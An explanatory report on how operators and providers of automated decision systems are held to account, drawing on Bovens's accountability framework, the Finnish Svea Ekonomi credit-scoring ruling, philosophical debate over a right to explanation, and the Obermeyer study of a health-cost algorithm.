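# What AI Systems and Their Operators Must Explain and Justify When Their Conduct Is Challenged

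## What does it mean for an AI system to be answerable for what it does?

Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The word comes from bookkeeping, and *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) traces it to 1085, when William I required England's property holders to render a count of what they owned. Citizens now expect authorities to account to them instead. The subject has come to include AI systems because banks, welfare offices and shops began to let these systems make decisions about people, and some of those people object.

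In this report, the affected person is the person whom the AI system's decision or action concerned or harmed. The operator is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, called the "deployer" in EU law. The provider is the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market. If a bank buys a credit-scoring model and uses it to turn down a customer, the bank is the operator, the firm that built the model is the provider, and the customer is the affected person. A bank that builds its own model for its own lending does the work of both operator and provider.

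### An actor and a forum

In Bovens's definition, an actor gives an account to a forum, which may be a person, such as a manager or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum may ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Each part of Bovens's definition of accountability excludes something. A company that publishes its source code is transparent, but Bovens would not call it accountable unless a particular forum examines the code and can demand answers about it. A public consultation held before the system goes live doesn't qualify either, because there is no conduct yet to account for. Scholars disagree about the last part, consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction, even if none is ever imposed, separates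 being held to account from providing information without commitment. He uses the the broader word "consequences" instead of "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still get things put right.

People also use "accountable" as praise. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this sense "accountability as a virtue", a willingness to act openly and fairly, and points out that nobody agrees on the standards for it. A person refused a loan needs accountability as a mechanism, which is easier to check because one can ask who was able to question the actor and what consequences it could have faced.

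### A refused loan in Finland

In July 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a sparsely populated rural area, who was trying to buy building materials online. AlgorithmWatch followed the case to its end in *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. The case went through information, debate and judgment, the three phases into which Bovens divides account-giving.

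In the information phase, the actor tells the forum what it did. In this case, the first forum was the customer, who asked for reasons. Svea Ekonomi first replied that its decision required no justification. It then said it had relied on a credit score from an outside scoring service, that such services apply statistical methods to data from several databases, and that the result could differ a good deal from the applicant's own profile. It agreed this might seem unfair.

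The man had no payment defaults on record, so the system scored him on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. It awarded points based on the share of people in each group with a poor credit history. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The lender did not check his income, and the application form did not require it.

In the debate phase, the forum can question the account and the actor can defend it. The man petitioned the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and concluded that the method broke the Non-Discrimination Act. The lender defended its procedure on economic grounds, according to the ombudsman's statement published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. The two sides could not settle, and the ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal.

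In the spring of 2018, the tribunal found multiple discrimination, prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros to enforce the prohibition. Svea Ekonomi said it would appeal but never did. The ombudsman had asked the questions and the tribunal imposed the consequence, a division of labour that Bovens treats as ordinary.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) borrows a list of four remedies from work on public services: redress (correcting the error), sanctions on those responsible, compensation, and a guarantee that the failure will not recur. The Finnish order mainly provided the last of these, with a sanction held in reserve. It protected later applicants but did not require the lender to give this applicant his credit, and by then more than two and a half years had passed since he wanted the building materials. The original decision was not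 reversed, even though every element of accountability in Bovens's sense was present.

The same lender also had to answer to the Data Protection Ombudsman, a separate Finnish authority, after a different customer complained. The Ombudsman objected to a categorical upper age limit in the credit assessment. According to a notice on the European Data Protection Board's website, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), the authority told the company to give that customer information on the logic of the automated decision, its role in the refusal and its consequences. Bovens uses the term "the problem of many eyes" for situations like this, where an actor faces several forums with different questions and ideas of good conduct. An answer that satisfies one forum may be irrelevant to another.

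### Explanation, justification, contestation and recourse

Disputes of this kind involve four things that are easy to confuse.

| Term | Meaning | Direction in time | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Information about how a decision or action came about | Back | One decision, or the general working of the system |
| Justification | Reasons why a decision, or the rule or system behind it, is acceptable | Back to a decision, or towards a practice still in use | One decision, but often the use of the system as a whole |
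| Contestation | Challenging a past decision as wrong in order to have it corrected | Back | One decision |
| Recourse | Advice on what a person can change to get a better decision next time, on the assumption that the past decision was right | Forward | One person's next decision |

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanation from justification by their aims. An explanation describes how the decision was made, and it succeeds if the recipient understands. A justification gives reasons to accept the result. In one of the paper's invented examples, a bank tells an applicant that it refused them because of a missed card payment and an income below the required threshold. This explains the refusal, but the applicant may still not know who set the threshold or why they chose that level.

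In the Finnish case, the explanation eventually became good enough that anybody could follow how the points added up. But as the explanation got clearer, the justification looked worse.

For Tajouri and colleagues, a justification has to make the decision acceptable to its recipient. That test is demanding and slightly odd, since some people will never accept a refusal and others will accept a bad reason if the bank is polite. The Finnish tribunal applied the law instead. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reserve "justification" for the question of whether an organisation may defensibly use a model at all, for everyone it might be applied to. They divide that question into a part about reliability and a moral part about matters such as fairness and legitimacy.

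The tribunal's criticisms of Svea Ekonomi fell under both. It objected to the score's reliability, holding that nobody's ability to repay can be deduced from where they live, even with statistical methods. It also counted the use of gender as discrimination, although gender may well have had some predictive value, since men default more often than women according to AlgorithmWatch. Proving the model accurate would have answered only the first objection.

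Both the broad and the narrow use of the word are worth keeping. A system that is defensible overall can still make a single decision that lacks a justification, such as refusing an applicant because somebody entered another person's default in the applicant's file.

Someone who seeks recourse accepts the decision as sound and wants to know how to do better, a setting that Huang and Grote call cooperative. Someone who contests a decision thinks it was wrong, and the setting is adversarial because the organisation may prefer that nobody finds the error. Both can use a counterfactual explanation, which states what changes to the input would have changed the output. In the standard example, a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher.

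For the Finnish applicant, the corresponding statement was that he would have met the lender's criteria had he been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. This statement, which the tribunal called remarkable, is absurd as advice but provides most of the case for contesting the decision. Huang and Grote argue more generally that the features that matter for contestation, such as race or gender, tend to be ones a person cannot easily change, whereas recourse concerns only features a person can change. One counterfactual will therefore rarely serve both purposes, and an operator can reply to an objection with perfectly good recourse ("earn more, then apply again") but leave the objection unanswered.

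Huang and Grote put the burden of proving that a model is reliable on developers and decision-making authorities, but they put the burden of finding an error in a single decision on the person who contests it. They define contestability by the information available to that person, though they acknowledge that the information is of no use without suitable legal arrangements. A fuller definition would also require a procedure in which the person can use the information. The man in Finland had little more than the lender's general remarks about statistics when he went to the ombudsman, but he had a procedure to use and an official with time to investigate.

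His complaint also shows how contestation can lead to questions of justification, because he challenged one refusal and the tribunal ended up judging the method behind it. FIN-FSA, the Finnish financial supervisor, then drew on the decision in guidance to banks in general, under which a bank that uses prohibited grounds of discrimination in its credit decisions needs a legal justification for treating people differently.

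### Why AI agents make the question harder

A credit score is one output from one set of inputs, whereas an AI agent takes actions over several steps, for example by using software tools, with little human direction. When the result is bad, it may be unclear which step to object to.

Cranefield and Oren describe an invented earthquake relief effort that uses robots and drones from a range of countries. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot on a narrow route and takes a detour, which delays it by an hour. On the detour it runs into an unmapped obstacle, and another robot has to come and clear the way. This takes several more hours, and the wounded people waiting for the supplies get much worse. The human controller asks why the supply robot did not take the direct route, and is told that a rescue robot on a high-priority rescue was in the way. The controller also asks why the supply robot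 did not request a fresh aerial map. The answer is that it had a rule to do so only if its map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old.

There was a decent reason for every step, but the outcome was still a disaster for the wounded. Any fault lies in the rule about map age, which the controller changes for all the robots. The controller also orders more frequent mapping flights and postpones the drones' maintenance to make room for them. Some days later several drones stop working, and the controller, who was the forum in the first inquiry, becomes an actor in a second one when a superior starts asking questions.

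The story is fiction, and generous fiction. Its robots remember every step, know which rule they applied and answer truthfully.

Outside tools and instructions from several parties make an agent's conduct harder still to explain, even on an everyday errand. Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a cheap printer and it orders an expensive one. The request may have been vague. The company that supplies the agent may have told it always to prefer certain shops. Another firm's price-comparison tool may have returned last month's price, or the seller's web page may have contained text that the agent treated as a command. Some of these causes lie in the system and its inputs and others in human choices, and no single party is likely to hold the evidence about all of them. The customer would also want a refund, which is a different remedy from having a score recalculated.

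Bovens describes the same difficulty, usually called the problem of many hands, in government departments, where so many officials work on a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, argue that opaque and unpredictable AI systems create much the same problem. They warn of accountability gaps, where nobody answers for the outcome, and surpluses, where procedures accumulate without helping anyone.

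### Who gives the account?

Calling an AI system answerable can mean either that the system is itself the actor that answers to the forum, or that an organisation behind it answers for what the system did.

Most writing on AI accountability focuses on organisations. In Novelli and colleagues' loan example, a bank that uses an AI system is accountable to a customer for its creditworthiness algorithm, and the customer can request an explanation and possibly get a revision. In Finland, too, the lender was held to account, although the score came from an outside supplier. According to Bovens, courts like to hold the organisation itself to account because they then need not work out which official did what. An organisation can also pay a fine and withdraw a rule.

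Cranefield and Oren ask instead what it would take for a software agent to take part in the accountability relation itself, giving accounts as well as demanding them. The earthquake story shows the appeal, since the controller gets an answer from each robot within the same inquiry. But Novelli and colleagues hold that accountability requires the actor to recognise the forum's authority over it, and it is not obvious what such recognition would be in software. It is also unclear what would count as a consequence. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, insists that there is no accountability without sanctions, and adds a further stage after the sanction in which the AI is updated. A system can be updated, but it is debatable whether the system or its provider has then faced a consequence.

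Kun allows for a debate either between the forum and the AI or between the forum and a party responsible for the AI. A forum could also take its information from the system and direct its judgment at the organisation. The debate phase is harder to split between them, because somebody has to answer the follow-up questions, and the system and the organisation may give different answers.

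## Is anyone owed an explanation or a justification?

Svea Ekonomi first told its customer that it did not have to justify the refusal. The Finnish authorities disagreed, but they were applying statutes, and statutes can create duties that nobody had before. Philosophers have asked whether an operator would owe affected people an explanation or a justification even if no law required one. Some deny that it would, and those who accept such a duty disagree about what the operator has to provide.

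That second disagreement has practical effects. European Union law gives some people a right to an explanation so that they can contest a decision, but *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) points out that the legislation does not state why contesting is worth protecting. It might be valuable because it catches errors, because people deserve the chance to answer back even when the decision was right, or both. If only errors matter, an audit that catches more of them would do just as well.

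### Informed self-advocacy

Much of the debate responds to *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022), which treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Vredenburgh requires any proposed right to protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, to protect it better than the alternatives would, and to impose no burden that anyone could reasonably reject.

The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which means having a say in the rules, planning one's life to meet them, and getting mistakes and unfairness corrected. People need it most in institutions that have power over them and that they cannot avoid, including private ones that distribute goods people can hardly do without. One of Vredenburgh's examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The city used its results in deciding whom to fire,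 and the teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Without an explanation, a teacher can neither work towards a better score nor show that the score is wrong.

Vredenburgh would require operators to state the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, or for applying it to the case. Vredenburgh calls this a normative explanation, but it is closer to a justification, since it can leave out how the system arrived at its result. Operators would also have to provide general causal information, such as what borrowers who repay their loans tend to have in common, so that people know what to change.

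People need the reasons for a decision, even if evidence of unfairness might be easier to provide, because without the reasons they have little to argue with. For example, some employers use credit scores as a stand-in for trustworthiness. An applicant who learns that she lost the job because of a low credit score has evidence, but she probably doesn't know what the employer took the score to show, or that it is a doubtful measure of it.

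### The right to justification and public reason

Unlike Vredenburgh, who starts from an interest, the political philosopher Rainer Forst starts from a person's standing as an equal. In *The Noumenal Republic* and earlier books, he holds that people have a right not to live under norms that nobody can adequately justify to them. The justification must be reciprocal, so nobody may claim a privilege they deny to others or simply assume that others share their values. It must also be general, meaning that everyone affected could share the reasons.

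A lender that took this seriously would need a reason for scoring people by mother tongue that it could give a Finnish speaker. "It saves us money" would not do, because it counts only the lender's interests. The customer's acceptance of the refusal would not be enough either. In *Noumenal Power, Reasons, and Justification*, Bajaj and Rossi (2018), who criticise the theory, credit Forst with recognising that ideology can distort how people justify power.

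In 2018, Reuben Binns applied John Rawls's related idea of public reason to algorithms. In the passage that Huang and Grote quote, Binns requires rules, institutions and decisions to rest on common principles, not on controversial claims that citizens might reasonably reject. Suppose a welfare office used a model that favoured married claimants because its designers thought marriage morally better. The model might work exactly as intended and still fail this test. To pass, the office would have to state the values behind the model and defend them in terms that unmarried claimants could also accept. It would have to describe the model's internal workings only where they affected which values the model applied.

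### Legitimate power

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar focuses less on the person refused than on everyone else. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return, and argues that good ends alone do not make it acceptable. Those who hold power must also follow proper procedures and have the right to hold it, which comes from the authorisation of the people subject to it. Those people must be able to find out whether both conditions are met, a requirement Lazar calls publicity.

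Lazar illustrates publicity with a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them in private and keeps no record. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, nobody can show that the constable has the authority to give the order. Lazar concludes that the town tried but failed to give the constables authority.

Under Lazar's argument, an operator would have to show which rules its system applied, what data it was trained on, whether it treats like cases alike and who authorised its use. The operator would owe this mainly to the political community, in a form that a reasonably competent citizen could follow. It would not have to explain every decision, provided it could do so when asked, and an account of the whole system can be enough. If openness would help people game the system, the operator could explain itself to the public's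 representatives instead. It would then have done its duty even if the affected person heard nothing. Lazar presents the argument as a complement to Vredenburgh's, and on its own it would offer little comfort to someone whose application had been refused.

### Is there a double standard?

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that taking the case for explaining automated decisions seriously would require us to scrutinise institutions far more closely than anyone ever scrutinised bank managers or actuaries. For generations, bank managers turned people down without explaining much about how they decided. Banking, medicine, policing and much else would need an overhaul. Taylor does not think this difficulty refutes the right, but it means the argument for the right has to be very strong.

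In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that defenders of the right have no good grounds for applying it to certain automated decisions but not to similar areas of social and scientific policy. Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether we hold algorithms to a standard that people cannot meet. A loan officer, for example, may not know why one applicant seemed less reliable than another, and may come up with a reason afterwards.

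Lazar replies that nobody needs to look inside the loan officer's head. The officer can say which procedure she followed, what evidence she used and whether she treated similar applicants alike, and an operator can answer the same questions about a model. Vredenburgh's argument applies to any opaque institution with enough power over people, not just to machines, and some law already works this way. Under British guidance on workplace discipline, for instance, employers should have clear rules and record their reasons.

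These replies answer the charge of inconsistency by extending the duty to human bureaucracies, which makes it more burdensome, so Taylor's point about the burden still holds. Against Karlan and Kugelberg, a defender could add that a loan refusal, unlike most policy, singles out one person. Lazar cannot easily use that answer, because a duty owed to the whole community would seem to cover policy as well.

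Sometimes people are right not to insist on reasons. Most patients would prefer a more effective drug to one that doctors understand better, and the philosopher Alex London has used medicine to question the general demand for explanations. Lazar accepts the example but does not think it undermines that demand. Researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials, patients usually have grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to get better. By contrast, a welfare office under pressure to cut spending does not share the aim of a claimant who needs the money.

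### Can anybody supply the explanation, and can anybody use it?

Taylor also doubts that operators can provide what the right would demand. With complex models, it may be impossible to say reliably which factors determined a decision. Even a correct answer may not be enough. Suppose a bank tells a mortgage applicant that a short loan history counted against her. The bank may treat loan history as a sign of responsible borrowing, or the history may matter only because it correlates with wealth, which would be less fair. To know which, she needs the reason it counted, and Taylor suggests that an automated system, like a cloud that rains, has no reasons to give.

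Taylor allows that the system might have reasons by proxy, those of the company using it, but notes that companies often hide these too. That seems a weak ground for denying the duty, because companies choose to hide their reasons and a right to explanation would exist partly to stop them.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu think people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. They distinguish motivating reasons, which led somebody to decide as they did, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the decision. They agree that an effective explanation would need motivating reasons and that AI systems cannot supply them, but they hold that a justification needs only normative reasons. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) similarly argue in *All you need is…. justification* that showing why a decision is correct does more for fairness and contestability than showing how the algorithm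 works.

This way of defending justification has a drawback. A bank that refused an applicant because of somebody else's default could later search her file and find a good reason to refuse her. She would have a justification for the outcome but would not know that the bank had made a mistake. Lazar similarly worries that a justification alone doesn't show how the powerful reached their decision or whether they had the authority to make it.

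Taylor proposes judging systems by their outcomes instead of asking for reasons. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to object to it, however it works internally. Karlan and Kugelberg also think other means usually work better than explanations. They consider a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason and a right to a higher-level account of a whole system, and conclude that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what its defenders want. They make an exception for cases where only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think these are too rare and scattered to support a right.

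Huang and Grote answer that these alternatives leave out the individual's agency. An audit may show that a lender treats men and women equally, but it gives a woman with an error in her file nothing to act on. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well information about outcomes can protect people's autonomy. It is also hard to know how rare it is for an explanation to expose a bad decision if the people affected never get one.

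Even a true explanation is useless to someone who cannot understand it. According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo (2025) argue that laypeople lack the statistical and subject knowledge to interpret explanations of algorithms correctly. They would have independent institutions establish that a system is safe, as happens with medicines. Vredenburgh proposes giving people free experts and advocates, much as welfare systems have caseworkers. If the stakes are high and the system distributes harms or entitlements, Vredenburgh would also rule out procedures so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to comply.

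The experts would be expensive. Vredenburgh suggests that AI systems could do some of the explaining where individual decisions matter less, with people handling appeals. In *Can large language models help solve the cost problem*, Munch and Bjerring (2025) examine whether language models could reduce the cost. Who employs the experts also matters, because a claimant may reasonably distrust one who works for the office that refused her.

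Others avoid the problem by basing the duty on something other than what the affected person can do with the information. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which cover both what decision-makers find out and how they act on it, and that automated systems sometimes violate these duties. On this view, a bank can wrong an applicant by not considering her properly, even if she would never have read an explanation. Dishaw's *The Right to a Justification* (2025) also looks for a deeper basis than self-advocacy, according to Huang and Grote, and holds that a justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision.

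If Grant and colleagues are right, an operator owes people consideration as well as fewer errors. Audits catch more errors, but they cannot consider an applicant on a bank's behalf. The researchers' argument is less helpful on what the bank must then tell her, since a decision-maker could in principle consider someone carefully and say nothing.

### A benefit refusal and a hiring filter

Two real cases help test these arguments. In Indiana, a pilot programme automated welfare eligibility decisions, and some denial notices gave the reason as "failure to cooperate". In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs. He was qualified, but every application involved a personality test and every employer turned him down.

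| Basis of the duty | Does it cover the benefit refusal? | Does it cover the hiring filter? | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed self-advocacy | Yes | Yes, but perhaps not every rejection | The rule and the reasons for it, with help in applying them to one's own case |
| Right to justification | Yes | Yes, if the filter is a norm that applicants live under | Reasons for the rule |
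| Public reason | Yes | Mostly through the laws that govern hiring | Reasons for the rule and the values behind it |
| Legitimate power | Yes | In part | Assurance about the whole system |
| Duties of consideration | Yes | Yes | Proper attention to the individual |

All five cover the benefit refusal. The state is using power over people who cannot go elsewhere, and it is withholding something they may be entitled to. Public lawyers have a version of the duty too. *Justifying the culture of justification* (Moller, 2019) discusses the view that courts should make sure the state can justify the substance of every act that affects a person.

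The explanation a claimant needs depends on what went wrong. Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, Robodebt, assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to many people with seasonal or irregular work. According to Vredenburgh, once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own case. An explanation of the system was enough because the rule itself was wrong.

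The rule in Indiana might have been sensible, but a claimant who had left out a form or missed a signature line needed to know which one, and she couldn't learn that from a general description of the system. A state senator recalled that people used to be able to phone their caseworker and ask. Vredenburgh cites this to show why people need experts, but it also suggests that high-level rules are not always enough and that somebody has to look at the individual file.

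The arguments give different answers about the hiring filter. Lazar distinguishes public bodies, which act in the community's name, from private companies, which act on its behalf or only with its permission. A shop choosing its staff acts only with permission. It must be able to show that it is staying within what the community permits, but the stricter procedural standards may not apply to it. That changes somewhat if many employers buy the same test, because Lazar holds that small effects on many people can add up to a great deal of power.

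Vredenburgh applies the argument to private employers but leaves open whether they must explain most hiring decisions. One job rejection usually matters less than one refusal of credit, and a firm may not have to justify its hiring method until there is evidence of unfairness. Grant and colleagues put less weight on the distinction between public and private decision-makers, since they open with an example of each, a request for parole and a loan.

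Waiting for evidence of unfairness might not have helped Behm. American regulators look for it by comparing how often employers hire people from different groups, and as a rough rule they take notice when one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. A test that 50 of every 100 men passed would attract attention if fewer than 40 of every 100 women passed it. Behm had bipolar disorder, and employers seldom know which applicants have it, so they could not easily make this comparison.

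A job applicant learned that he had scored "red", the lowest result on a personality test, only because a friend told him. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that this might be discrimination and filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Most applicants don't have a father with legal training. Vredenburgh would give them a free adviser, who could collect similar complaints until a pattern appeared. The employer would then have to explain why a personality test should decide who gets a low-skill service job.

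## What can an objection be about, and who holds the evidence that answers it?

Kyle Behm could have objected to his "red" score by saying that the employer had mixed up his answers with someone else's, that the test had misjudged him, or that a personality test should not decide who gets a low-skill service job. His file would settle whether the answers were his, but not whether the employer should use the test at all, because the file might show that the test did exactly what the employer bought it to do.

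These objections concern different causes of conduct. A technical source is a cause in the system itself, such as input data, a trained model, a prompt or a faulty tool. A social source is a cause in human choices, such as a policy, a target, an instruction or the norms in training data. The operator and the affected person usually agree on what should have happened when the source is technical, so the operator has little left to defend once somebody proves the fault. But if the source is social, the operator can admit every fact and still say that the decision was right.

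### Faults in the system

The simplest fault is a wrong input. Huang and Grote imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank refuses on the grounds that her debt-to-income ratio is too high. A clerk may have mistyped a figure, the bank may have used the wrong formula, or its data may be out of date. A counterfactual explanation would expose the error only if it happened to mention the ratio and Aisha noticed that hers was already low enough. It would be easier for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is right. Neither can find the error alone, because the bank has the recorded figure and Aisha knows the true one.

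*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) adds the example of a credit file containing the records of another person with the same name. It proposes letting people run the model on a limited set of alternative inputs. If the corrected data reverse the decision, the operator can reject the new result only by doubting the model it relies on.

A prediction can be wrong even when the input is right. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. If the model is right about 95% of patients, he has to show that he probably belongs to the other 5%. To do that, he needs both his diagnosis and the pattern the model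 relied on, and he can get the pattern only from the hospital or the provider.

An AI agent can also go wrong because of something it received during a task, such as the old price or the seller's web page in the printer example. The best evidence is a copy of what the agent received. The tool's supplier or the website's owner may have changed the original since then, so the customer depends on someone having kept a log.

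Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can have unwanted side effects. So can a prompt, the text that gives a model its instructions. An operator might write "choose reliable shops" and find that its agent always buys from the most expensive one. To show that the wording caused this, somebody has to run the agent again with different wording, which a customer usually cannot do.

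### Choices behind the system

*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) uses Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's division of systems into three kinds, which helps locate the human choice. Some systems carry out an existing rule, as welfare eligibility software does, and people can object to that rule. Others learn to imitate past decisions, as some automated grading does, and adopt whatever standards the earlier graders applied. A third kind derives a rule from data after someone chooses what it should predict, as in predictive policing.

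Imitation can make a bad practice look neutral. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how St George's Medical School used an algorithm that was trained on its earlier admissions decisions and learned to screen out women and racial minorities. The algorithm discriminated because it accurately reproduced the school's record.

An organisation often cannot measure what it wants to know, so it chooses a substitute as its target. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a company that wants good employees and selects people who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this target puts them at a disadvantage even if they do the job better. The British Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect fraud, which depends on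 what a claimant intended. According to Coston, it used inaccuracy in the claim as a substitute, and so also counted honest mistakes. Independent investigations later found that the resulting algorithm's errors fell unevenly across groups, including by age and disability.

Accepting an error rate is also a choice. If Yaojun's hospital used its model on 100,000 patients, 95% accuracy would mean 5,000 wrong predictions. He may be able to prove that he is one of the 5,000. Whether 5,000 is too many depends on what happens to those patients and what the hospital would do without the model. Knowing more about how the model works would not settle this.

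The same sentence in a prompt can be a technical or a social source. If the operator wrote "choose reliable shops" carelessly, it will probably agree that the expensive printer was a mistake. If the operator told the agent to prefer shops that pay the operator a commission, the agent did what the operator wanted, and the customer needs to hear why the operator thought this acceptable.

| Source | Example of an objection | Evidence that would answer it | Who holds the evidence | What the person needs |
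|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | "That isn't my income." | The recorded and true values, and a new run with the true one | Operator or data supplier; affected person | Explanation |
| Model error | "The pattern doesn't fit my case." | The pattern the model used, and facts that make the person an exception | Provider or operator; affected person | Explanation |
| Tool fault | "The price was a month old." | What the tool returned, and when | Tool supplier; operator, if it kept a log | Explanation |
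| Retrieved text | "The agent acted on a command hidden in a web page." | A copy of the page as the agent received it | Website owner; operator, if it kept a copy | Explanation |
| Fine-tuning | "The extra training had a side effect." | The training examples, and tests of the model with and without them | Whoever fine-tuned the model | Explanation, if nobody intended the effect |
| Prompt | "The wording produced the wrong result." | The full prompt, and tests with other wording | Operator; provider, for any instructions it added | Explanation, if nobody intended the effect |
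| Rule applied | "This shouldn't count against anyone." | The rule, who approved it and why | Operator, or the lawmaker behind the rule | Justification |
| Target | "You predicted the wrong thing." | Results for different groups, compared with results from other targets | Provider and operator | Justification |
| Accepted error rate | "You get too many people wrong." | Error rates, the harm each kind of error does, and the reasons for accepting them | Provider and operator | Justification |
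| Operator's instructions | "You told it to favour your partners." | The instructions and the reasons for them | Operator | Justification |
| Norms in training data | "It learned standards that I reject." | Where the examples came from, who selected them and what effect they had | Provider, or whoever fine-tuned the model | Justification |

A person who needs a justification usually needs an explanation first, because she can't object to a target without knowing what it is. The categories also overlap, and an operator may prefer to treat a social source as a technical one. If the applicant in the Finnish case had complained only that Svea Ekonomi never checked his income, the lender could have added the figure to his file and kept scoring everyone else by language and gender.

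### Explanations that people cannot test

In nearly every row of the table, the affected person lacks at least part of the evidence. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that this is why explanations so often fail to help. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 cannot check the score, try other inputs or compare herself with similar people. Stewart says a challenge can fail because the person doesn't know the reason for the decision, cannot get evidence about it, or has evidence but nowhere to take it. It can also fail because the forum has no clear standards, or because the organisation corrects nothing after she wins.

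Stewart examined 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had some evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. Stewart attributes the gap largely to selection, because people with strong cases are more likely to sue and to obtain documents. The ten who lost without evidence might therefore still have lost with it. One researcher did all the coding and, in borderline cases, counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims. That rule would tend to put stronger cases in the group counted as having evidence.

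Stewart would let affected people rerun the system with altered inputs, without seeing inside it. Aisha could use such a right to find out how the bank's error had affected her result. It would help her much less in challenging a badly chosen target, because changing her own inputs would not show her how other people with the same score turn out.

### Health costs in place of health needs

American health systems run care programmes for patients with complex needs. The programmes pay for dedicated nurses and extra appointments, so places are scarce. Health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a leading tool at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079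 Black and 43,539 White patients. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for patients above the 55th percentile.

The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, along with details such as age and sex, but not race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and the health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need.

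To test for bias, the researchers asked whether Black and White patients with the same score had the same outcomes on average. In symbols, an unbiased score satisfies

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

where E is the average, Y the outcome, R the score, and W and B stand for White and Black patients. With cost as the outcome, the algorithm roughly passed. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. With health as the outcome, it failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

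The two results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on possible reasons, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the combination of reasons, people who had received less care looked healthier than they were.

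Suppose a Black patient just below the cut-off asks why she did not qualify. The hospital gives her a complete and accurate account of the algorithm. It lists every claim the algorithm used and the effect of each, and shows that her data were correct and did not include her race. It also tells her that she would have qualified if her predicted costs had been higher. This helps her see what to object to. But her objection is that cost is the wrong thing to predict, and more detail about how the algorithm predicts cost cannot answer that.

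A defence of cost as the target might answer the objection. The researchers think the manufacturer's choice was reasonable on its face, because the programmes exist partly to save money, patients with the highest future costs might benefit most, and insurers already have good data on spending. Much of the industry made the same choice. But the programmes do not reduce all kinds of spending. They mainly prevent emergencies, and they increase spending on services such as primary care and help at home.

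Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
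| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost captured about a quarter less of the spending and nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. These figures show what a health system gives up by choosing cost, and any honest justification of that choice would have to address the loss. They don't settle which target is right, since a health system might have good reasons to care about spending.

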